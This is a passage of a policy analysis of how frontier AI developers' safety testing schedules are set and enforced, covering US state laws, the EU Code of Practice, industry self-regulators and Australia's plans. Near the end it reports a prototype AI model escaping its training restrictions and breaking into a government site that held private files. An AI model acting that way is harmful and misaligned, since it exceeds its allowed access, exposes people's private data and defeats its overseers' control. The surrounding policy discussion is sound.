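Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and reasons.

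Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies for each criterion. This suggests that developers drafting a common schedule could produce a much stronger document than most of them have now, using practices that already exist.

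Making these schedules legally binding would still leave a serious gap. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are prepared to accept. A judge can't decide whether a company's programme is effective if the company has never stated the risk limit it is meant to stay within. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has yet identified. Their frameworks concentrate on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

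There are reasons for some caution about the exact percentages. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, was also the lead author of the risk management template from which the criteria came, so a low score partly reflects how far a framework differs from the authors' own idea of a good one. The authors also graded whether a commitment was on paper, not whether the company kept it or whether it was any good. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

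The study's findings about wording are easier to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. OpenAI's later governance framework similarly provides for an assessment that "may take place". Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic is a partial exception here, since it publishes its changes and usually gives reasons, though readers may not find all of them convincing.

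### Hassabis's proposal for a test before release

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry fund a standards body to test the most powerful models before release. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board.

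Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the body's testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. The rule would apply to models from any country, including those their developers gave away. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The companies had a recent reason to want this. In June the US commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models under export controls, days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around a safeguard on one of them. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw but switched both models off worldwide, then spent two weeks negotiating their return without an agreed procedure. A published test would make such decisions more predictable, although the government could still impose export controls.

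The proposal specifies little about when models would be tested. It fixes one event, the test before release, so a company could use a model internally for months before that. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so read literally, it would allow a developer to hand over its model the day before launch, whereas the EU's Code of Practice recommends a minimum period of access for testers. Hassabis envisaged a managed process for fixing flaws that emerge after release, but the reported proposal sets no interval for repeat tests.

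The FAA made the corrosion programmes compulsory before they had been shown to work, whereas Hassabis would wait until the AI tests had been shown to work before making them compulsory. That is reasonable if the early tests are likely to be poor, but it leaves open what would count as proof. If every model passes for a year, the models may be safe or the test may be too easy. To find out which, the body would need to try the protocol on models with known dangerous abilities, or compare the test results with what went wrong later.

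The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is the only major developer outside the industry's Frontier Model Forum, called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objected to the voluntary stage because "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard."

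### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Unlike FINRA, it would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the original report on the plan. Besides setting testing standards, it would set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors, according to Stan's summary of later coverage. In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still discussing candidates for chief executive.

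Certifying auditors could become the authority's most important power. If a law required developers to hire an auditor and the authority's certificate became the usual qualification, developers would have a say in who was allowed to audit them.

The Straits Times reported that the head of Cohere, a competitor of the leading American developers, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere had the lowest score of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, so a demanding common standard would probably burden it more than most. His objection still has merit, because a standard written by three companies is likely to resemble what they already do. A smaller company might then have to copy expensive tests that don't suit its models.

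## How do existing laws hold developers to testing plans they wrote themselves?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The duty to test models, and the timing of those tests, come from what the developer wrote in its framework. None of the three laws directly orders a test or sets how often a developer must test its models.

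### One template in three states

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template".

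The laws apply to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it is covered. Only *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a framework. New York originally based this second threshold on computing power but switched to California's revenue test in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a leading model without having a framework, though it would still have to publish a short report with each release and report serious incidents.

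| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
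| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, possibly with the state's agreement |
| When duties start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Framework and audit: January 1, 2028; most others: January 1, 2027 |
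| Test interval fixed by law | None | None | None |

### What the laws require on testing

Several of the ten topics in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concern testing. A developer must describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors and how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so a framework need not mention tests for smaller harms.

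SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it approaches using third parties, so a developer that hardly uses them could apparently comply by saying so. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* overstates this requirement when it summarises the law as requiring frameworks to include independent assessments.

The closest requirement to a compulsory initial test is the report due with each release. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, including their results. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so the developer largely decides which modifications require one. If Larkfield, the invented company, counted only large increases in training computation as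 substantial, adding the tool that let its model act on outside servers would not require a report. The attorney general might object that the change was substantial regardless of what Larkfield's framework said.

Using a model inside the company does not count as releasing it. For internal use, the laws require developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" every three months. This is the only interval in the three laws that resembles a testing schedule, but it applies to sending summaries, not to testing, so a developer that carried out no assessment in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send.

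Even this interval is adjustable. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) is stricter and requires the developer to get the agreement of a new office in the state's financial regulator. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the words "agreed upon by the Agency" come at the end of a long clause and may apply only to later updates to the schedule.

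Illinois's framework duty starts in 2028, but the sections on release reports and internal-use summaries have no start date of their own, so they apply when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. For a year, developers will apparently have to summarise assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though most will already have a framework for California.

### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

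Each law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" is a violation, for which the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The legislature doesn't have to decide how often developers should test, because the law holds them to the intervals they chose.

Suppose Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and its framework includes the whole protocol, with its 90-day interval. If August 2 passes without a test, the attorney general has to prove that the framework set that deadline and that Larkfield missed it. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed or that the test would have found anything, although the severity of the violation affects the penalty. Now suppose the 90-day interval appears only in an internal manual, and Larkfield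 promises in its framework to test "regularly". The attorney general would have to persuade a court that a three-month gap was not regular, and would probably lose.

The wording of the statutes does not settle whether a company must comply with its voluntary safety policy as well as the framework it publishes to satisfy the law. They define a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description rather well, so an attorney general could argue that the company must comply with it too. Anthropic could reply that the duty covers only the document it published to satisfy the law, and that punishing companies for breaking extra promises would discourage them from making any.

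### How a company may change its promise

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", which may mean leaving it unchanged. It can also rewrite the framework at any other time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the laws defines "material" or sets a standard for the justification, and the developer needs nobody's consent to make the change.

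For example, Larkfield could lengthen its repeat interval from 90 to 180 days on August 1 and publish the change on August 31. Until then, the published framework would still show a test due on August 2. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. Larkfield could answer that the 30 days allowed for publishing a change would be pointless if changes took effect only on publication. Either reading is plausible. If Larkfield waited until August 3 to make the change, though, it would already have missed the required test, and the amendment would not undo that.

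A developer might also lengthen a testing interval in steps and call each one immaterial. Eight successive increases of 10% would lengthen a 90-day interval to 193 days. Under the corrosion programmes, FAA inspectors had to watch for routine use of a similar 10% margin.

Apart from publicity, the only limit on changes is one the developer sets for itself. Its framework must explain how it revisits and updates the document, and the developer must comply with that part too. If Larkfield's framework allowed longer testing intervals only after 60 days' public notice, extending them without that notice would be a breach. But Larkfield could delete the notice rule first, unless it had also protected that rule.

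### Do the laws reward vague promises?

Binding companies to their own plans gives them a reason to avoid specific deadlines, and SB 53 includes no reward for being clear. Companies also have a reason to make precise promises that are easy to keep, such as one test a year with an action level that no model is likely to reach.

The hedged wording of OpenAI's legal framework fits this worry, but the laws can't be the only cause. Stelling and colleagues found similar phrases in frameworks that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect, so companies evidently want flexibility even when nobody can fine them.

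New York has done the most to limit vagueness. Its act requires developers to describe the ten topics "in detail", so the state can argue that a promise of only "regular" tests is not enough. The new office can make rules to implement the act, and it might use them to specify how much detail developers must give on timing. A rule that set the testing interval itself would be harder to defend, because the act goes on to mention extra reporting and publication requirements but no extra tests.

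California has yet to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report defends the law's basic approach, which lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. It argues that regulating too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. The report's contributors know the subject well but are not all disinterested. Some have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives the developers' reports.

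*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar view. Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments and because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write "90 days" into a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company write "periodically" in its own plan, since the company can replace a precise interval there within a day.

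#### Public comparison

The laws' first safeguard against weak testing plans is making them public. A developer that tests once a year looks bad beside one that tests every quarter, and journalists, customers and legislators can point out the difference. The California Legislature made this part of its case for SB 53, finding that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust.

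Stelling and colleagues have shown that outsiders can make these comparisons, but there is less evidence that companies respond to them. Each developer picks its own tests and thresholds, so companies' promises are much easier to compare than their results. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

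The biggest gap concerns internal use, because all three states exempt the internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. There are obvious security reasons for this, but it means readers can't compare how developers assess models their own staff already use.

#### Audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from transparency to verification.

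An auditor could catch missed tests and could also object if a framework omitted internal use, because the audit covers the duty to address all ten topics. But a framework that addressed every topic weakly would probably pass. The auditor's recommendations concern how the developer can better ensure compliance, and a developer that has promised little can comply easily.

#### Liability for false statements

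The ban on false statements covers more than the framework. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, whether in a blog post, a voluntary policy or an official document. Large developers are also liable for false claims about whether they follow their frameworks.

If Larkfield announced on September 1 that it tested its model every 90 days, it could be liable even if its framework contained no such interval. A vague claim could also be risky, for example if a company told the public that it tested "regularly" when it had run no tests for a year.

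The rule exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so it does little about a promise that the company made sincerely and later withdrew. A cautious lawyer would also respond to such liability by advising the company to say less, as far as the ten topics and the release reports allow.

Someone also has to know that the statement was false. Larkfield's testers can see whether a test took place on August 2, but outsiders can't. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, and both states require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has neither provision.

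These safeguards should work reasonably well against a company that breaks a clear promise or lies about keeping it, but they are much less useful when a company promises very little and does what it promised.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on February 24, 2026 removed that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

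Anthropic argued that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Critics worried that without a fixed stopping point, the danger could grow gradually and never force the company to halt. The newsletter Transformer headed its coverage *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic's new exception also applies when a race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic is probably right that stopping alone could be futile, but its old pledge was valuable mainly because it did not depend on what competitors were doing.

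SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, but the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its compliance framework. Anthropic therefore needed no legal justification for the change, unless the broad reading of "framework" is correct.

If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have broken the law by continuing development without adequate safeguards on February 23. From February 24 it could have done so lawfully, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general could have sued over a materially false justification, but not over a merely unconvincing one. Anthropic already publishes its revisions and usually explains them, so the law would hardly have changed what it did. The law would make more difference to a secretive company, which could no longer drop a commitment quietly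 or break it first and amend it afterwards.

A legislature that wanted firmer promises could make developers wait, say, 90 days after publishing a looser testing plan before following it, or require an agency's consent. New York already requires consent when a developer wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, and could extend that requirement to test intervals. But a slow or reluctant regulator could keep outdated tests in force, like those in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Companies would also consider how hard a promise is to withdraw before making it. Anthropic might not have made the pause pledge if it had known that it could never withdraw it.

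## How can one common schedule be imposed on every developer?

Each developer covered by the three state laws chooses its own test interval. To impose a common interval, a government has to bind companies that never agreed to the schedule and may have opposed it. The European Union, the American regulators of stockbrokers and power grids, and Australia's online-safety regulator all give legal force to rules drafted by others. They differ most in whether a company can decline the common rules and in how quickly those rules can change.

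### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to test their models, which none of the American state laws does. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks, but the article sets no dates.

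Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) supply the timing in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed them as independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's safety rules, they describe nine months of work and several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. They could argue over each draft but did not write it, whereas airlines and manufacturers did the drafting in the aviation working groups. The chairs mention difficult trade-offs without attributing them to anyone, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies changed the code.

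The code's main timing rules are these:

| Occasion | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First release in the EU | Full risk assessment, and a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models | Assessment before release; report by the release date, or up to 15 working days later if the office accepts an interim report |
| Trigger points that the developer chooses, such as dates, amounts of training or new tools | Lighter tests, which can be automated | As the developer's own framework provides |
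| A change or discovery that seriously undermines the case that the model is safe enough | New full assessment and updated report | Before release, for a deliberate change to a model on the market; otherwise within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| No particular event | Updated report on each of its most capable models on the market | Every six months, with exceptions |
| Review of the framework itself | Check whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |

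A full assessment means identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adding safeguards and starting again. The analysis must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as fixed tests.

A developer can skip the six-monthly report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if the developer plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as an approved reference model. Under the second exception, if the new release is delayed, the older model may stay on the market with an out-of-date report.

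Suppose the invented company Larkfield signs the code and releases its model in the EU on May 20. Its next report is due by November 20, unless it plans to release a stronger model on, say, December 10. Before giving customers a tool that lets the model act on outside servers, Larkfield will probably have to complete a new full assessment, because the code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. The missed August 2 test is a breach only if Larkfield made its 90-day interval one of its trigger points. Unlike SB 53, the code requires a developer to describe and justify its trigger points, so a promise to test "regularly" would hardly be enough.

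The EU's common document still lets each company write much of its own testing schedule. It is also weaker on internal deployment than on release. Samwald and colleagues let a developer use a model only if the risks are acceptable, but they require the first full assessment only before the model goes on the market. Until then, a model that staff use every day might undergo only the lighter tests.

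### What signing gains, and what refusing costs

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that refuses to sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. It can also expect more requests for information, including about modifications to its models, and for access to test them.

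Signatories to the code get friendlier treatment from their supervisor and a clearer idea of what will satisfy it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates this advantage by calling it a "presumption of conformity". Article 55 reserves that presumption for companies that follow a harmonised standard, a more formal kind of document. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

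That has been enough to attract most of the leading Western developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and China's leading developers are not on the list.

A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version. A company could therefore agree to report every six months under the current code but decline to sign a later version that set the interval at three months. It would then have to defend its own approach, but the code would not bind it to the new interval.

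A common schedule also has to suit companies of very different sizes. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to consider raising it. If that many models pass and the threshold stays where it is, rules drafted for OpenAI would apply to much smaller firms with older technology.

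### The power that Europe repealed

The Act originally gave the Commission a stronger option, which was to approve a code through an *implementing act*, a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of the member states. The Commission explained in guidance on a different code that this would give the code "general validity within the EU".

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, replaced the paragraph containing that power. The new version requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the legal obligations, monitor how well they work and publish its assessment. The paragraph no longer provides for general validity.

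The loss may be smaller than it looks. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on a Portuguese government website that apparently predates the change, describes general validity as a way for developers "to demonstrate compliance". On that reading, approval would have made the code an officially accepted way to comply throughout the EU, without forcing Meta to use it. The Act never defined general validity, and the Commission never used the power on this code, so no court had the chance to settle what the term meant.

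Under Article 56(9), the Commission may itself set common rules for every developer if developers and experts fail to finish a code on time or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. But the experts finished the code in July 2025 and the Commission found it adequate, so it would presumably have to reverse that finding first. It can't impose common rules merely because one company has declined to sign the code.

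### Harmonised standards

A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that one of Europe's official standards bodies writes at the Commission's request. These bodies are private organisations, and industry experts do much of the drafting. The Commission checks the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which following the code does not provide. A company may still use another method, but it has to prove that its method meets the law's requirements.

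A harmonised standard would eventually replace the code for frontier models, since Article 55 lets developers rely on a code only until such a standard exists. Producing one could take years. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for *high-risk* AI systems, a separate category that includes hiring and credit-scoring tools, and wanted them by April 2025. In July 2026 the European Union passed a law easing the rules on those systems and cited the late standards as one reason. The same law requires the Commission to request more standards, but again for high-risk systems rather than frontier models.

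Under Article 41, the Commission may issue its own *common specifications*, including for general-purpose models, if a standards body refuses a request, delivers late or writes something unsuitable, and no suitable standard is on the way. A developer that follows these specifications is presumed to comply, while one that doesn't must justify its own methods as at least equivalent.

That last rule is the closest EU law comes to the FAA's baseline programme. The Commission could write a 90-day testing interval into common specifications, and if Meta didn't follow it, Meta would have to show that its own testing was just as good. But the Commission would first have to request a standard, and could act only if the standards bodies failed to deliver it.

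### When a rule adopts a private standard

American regulators have a more direct method, called *incorporation by reference*. An agency issues a rule requiring companies to follow a named edition of a private document, and the document becomes part of the rule without the agency reprinting it. The FAA's corrosion directives incorporated the manufacturers' programmes this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission incorporates a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that sets out when and how power companies must inspect reactor parts, and adds its own conditions where it finds the code too weak.

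Under the federal regulations on incorporation, an agency adopts only the edition it names. Later revisions have no legal effect until the agency amends its rule, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. Suppose an agency adopts the 2027 edition of a joint AI testing schedule, which requires testing every 90 days. If the drafting group changes the interval to 30 or 180 days the following year, Larkfield is still legally required to test every 90 days until the agency amends its rule.

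This protects the public from an industry group that quietly loosens its standard, but it can also keep a bad rule in force. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, based its rule on flammable liquids on a 1969 fire code and was still enforcing it half a century later. AI models change much faster than storage tanks, so a fixed testing schedule would probably become outdated sooner.

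An agency may incorporate a document only if it is reasonably available to the people it affects. A testing schedule could easily meet that condition, but publishing the test questions would be risky because developers could train their models on them and some concern biological weapons. An agency would do better to incorporate the intervals, triggers and action levels and keep the test questions in a restricted annex that it could revise more often.

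### FINRA and NERC

A *self-regulatory organisation* is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. One example, FINRA, regulates stockbrokers and is the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid, but the industry drafts more of the rules.

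| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Owners, operators and users of the main power grid |
| Who drafts | Staff and committees; a board of industry and public members approves | Industry experts; companies and other interested groups then vote, and a standard needs a two-thirds majority |
| Supervising agency | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
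| What the agency may do with a draft | Approve or reject it; the SEC may also add to, delete or change FINRA's rules itself | Approve it or send it back; FERC may order NERC to address a subject, but can't write the standard |
| Who fines | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and then a federal court | NERC and its regional bodies, subject to FERC's review; FERC may also fine directly |
| How long approval takes | Normally at most 240 days after the SEC publishes the draft | No fixed limit |

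NERC's history is more instructive for AI because its standards used to be voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made reliability standards compulsory, and NERC submitted its existing standards to FERC. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107, which made the industry's existing text legally binding, and ordered NERC to improve 56 of those 83 afterward.

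One of the standards needing repair covered testing of the relays and other equipment that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong. It let each company choose its own test intervals, much as SB 53 lets each AI developer write its own plan, but it required the company to explain the basis for those intervals. FERC wanted maximum intervals that applied to every company. NERC's replacement, PRC-005-2, set them by type of equipment. A company had to test an ordinary relay at least every six years, but could wait up to twelve for one that continuously checked itself and raised an alarm when it failed.

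Companies could still earn longer intervals. A company with at least 60 similar components could set its own interval for the group if its records showed problems in no more than 4% of them. AI developers would struggle to use the same option, since a company rarely has 60 similar models and may retrain the ones it has before it can collect the records it needs.

FERC approved the new schedule in December 2013, six years and nine months after ordering it. At that pace, several generations of AI models would be released before a testing standard was approved. But NERC can move much faster. In March 2014, after gunmen had damaged a substation in California, FERC gave it 90 days to draft a standard on physical security. NERC submitted one in 77 days, and FERC approved it that November. The physical-security standard addressed a smaller question, but the deadline and the recent attack probably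 also sped up the work.

FERC cannot write a standard itself, which gives the industry some leverage, because voters who dislike an order can reject draft after draft. NERC has since changed its procedures so that its board can adopt a FERC-ordered standard that the voters reject. Anyone designing a similar body for AI would want that rule from the start, along with deadlines for both drafting and approval.

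### The constitutional limit on private rule-making

Congress can't require every developer to obey whatever an industry body decides. Under the *private non-delegation doctrine*, a private group may help make binding rules only if a government agency keeps real control over them.

The doctrine goes back to the coal industry in the 1930s. A federal law let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for every mine. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting above all that some companies were making law for their competitors. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission.

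The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company to estimate how much its telephone and internet subsidies would cost, and carriers had to pay charges based on the estimates. The challengers argued that the company was in effect setting a tax. The court disagreed because the company advised the commission, which made the decision.

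Lower courts have looked more closely at how much power the agency actually has. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a horse racing law because the Federal Trade Commission could reject a private authority's safety rules only if they were inconsistent with the statute, not because they were bad policy. A few weeks later Congress gave the commission power to change the rules, and the same court then accepted the rule-making.

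The law on enforcement is less settled. That court still objected in 2024 that the horse-racing authority could investigate and punish people without the commission's approval, while two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider these disputes in light of *Consumers' Research*, without deciding them itself. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision. An expelled broker can't do business, so it might go out of business before it could win the review. The ruling did not affect FINRA's ordinary fines.

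#### Would an AI standards body pass?

The reported plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI does not raise this problem, because the authority would have no government power to misuse and any company that objected could stay out.

If Congress ordered all developers to follow the authority's current schedule, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be making law for Cohere and Meta, much as the large coal producers did for the small ones. A board with a majority of independent experts, as Hassabis proposed, would weaken the objection that competitors were setting the rules, but a private body would still be in charge. Requiring the "current" schedule would also be a problem because every future vote of the authority would become federal law without review by any agency.

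A supervised version would have a good chance in court. The authority would draft the schedule, and a federal agency would publish it for comment and then approve, reject or amend it. FERC operates without the power to amend, but after the horse-racing cases Congress would be safer copying the SEC, which can rewrite FINRA's rules. The agency would also need enough people who understood AI testing to disagree with the authority sometimes, because if it always approved, challengers could argue that its control wasn't real.

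Penalties would need similar care. Suppose the authority fined Larkfield for missing its August 2 test, and Larkfield could appeal to the agency before the fine was due. Courts have long accepted a similar arrangement at FINRA. An order to switch off the model at once would be more like Alpine's expulsion. If there was no time for an appeal, it would be safer for the authority to recommend the shutdown and the agency to order it.

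### Australia's online-safety codes

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations draft codes for their part of the internet industry, such as social media or search engines. The eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, registers a code if it contains appropriate safeguards for the community. If it doesn't, the commissioner can write a binding standard instead. A registered code applies to every company in that part of the industry, including those that took no part in drafting it.

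In April 2022 the commissioner asked the associations for codes on the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. In June 2023 she accepted five drafts and refused two, which covered messaging services and a broad group of websites and file-storage services. The standards she wrote in their place took effect in December 2024. Industry therefore got most of what it had drafted, but it knew throughout that the commissioner could replace a weak draft with her own rules. The EU's fallback power creates a similar threat, though the Commission has less reason to use it now that it has approved the code.

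New technology can make a common text outdated before it takes effect, as happened with the search-engine code. While the associations were finishing it, Microsoft and Google announced that they were adding generative AI to their search engines, which the draft did not cover. The commissioner held the code back, asked for a new version, and registered it about three months later, in September 2023. It took effect the following March. A drafting group and a regulator can evidently move quickly when the gap is obvious and the rest of the text is ready.

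A company that breaks a standard is liable immediately, whereas one that breaks a code first receives a direction to comply and faces a penalty only if it ignores that direction. The maximum penalty is now A$49.5 million in either case. Under a code of this kind, Larkfield could miss the August 2 test, wait for the direction and then run the test without paying anything. That may be tolerable for a content filter that a company can repair, but it is a poor fit for a test that is meant to happen before any damage occurs.

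### Australia's plan for frontier AI

According to Piper Alderman, the mandatory standards that Australia announced in November 2026 would require frontier AI companies to keep their models secure at every stage, identify and manage serious risks, and let outsiders evaluate the models. Companies would also have to report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the planned regulator technical help.

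The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in June a prototype OpenAI model got past its restrictions during training and broke into a government health-statistics site, including a section that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September, by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day. An official review made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. One was to consider making it compulsory to report this kind of AI misbehaviour within a set time.

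None of the six duties sets a testing schedule yet. The announcement includes no draft law or starting date, and it doesn't specify what an independent evaluation would involve or who would write the detailed standards. The government could give that job to the new regulator, or follow the online-safety model and let developers write the first draft. The promise to update the standards matters more for timing than anything else in the plan, because it suggests that the regulator could change a test interval without waiting for parliament.

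### What Washington has asked for

The US government has chosen voluntary arrangements, although it came close to something stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing such models only after they had been "proven safe".

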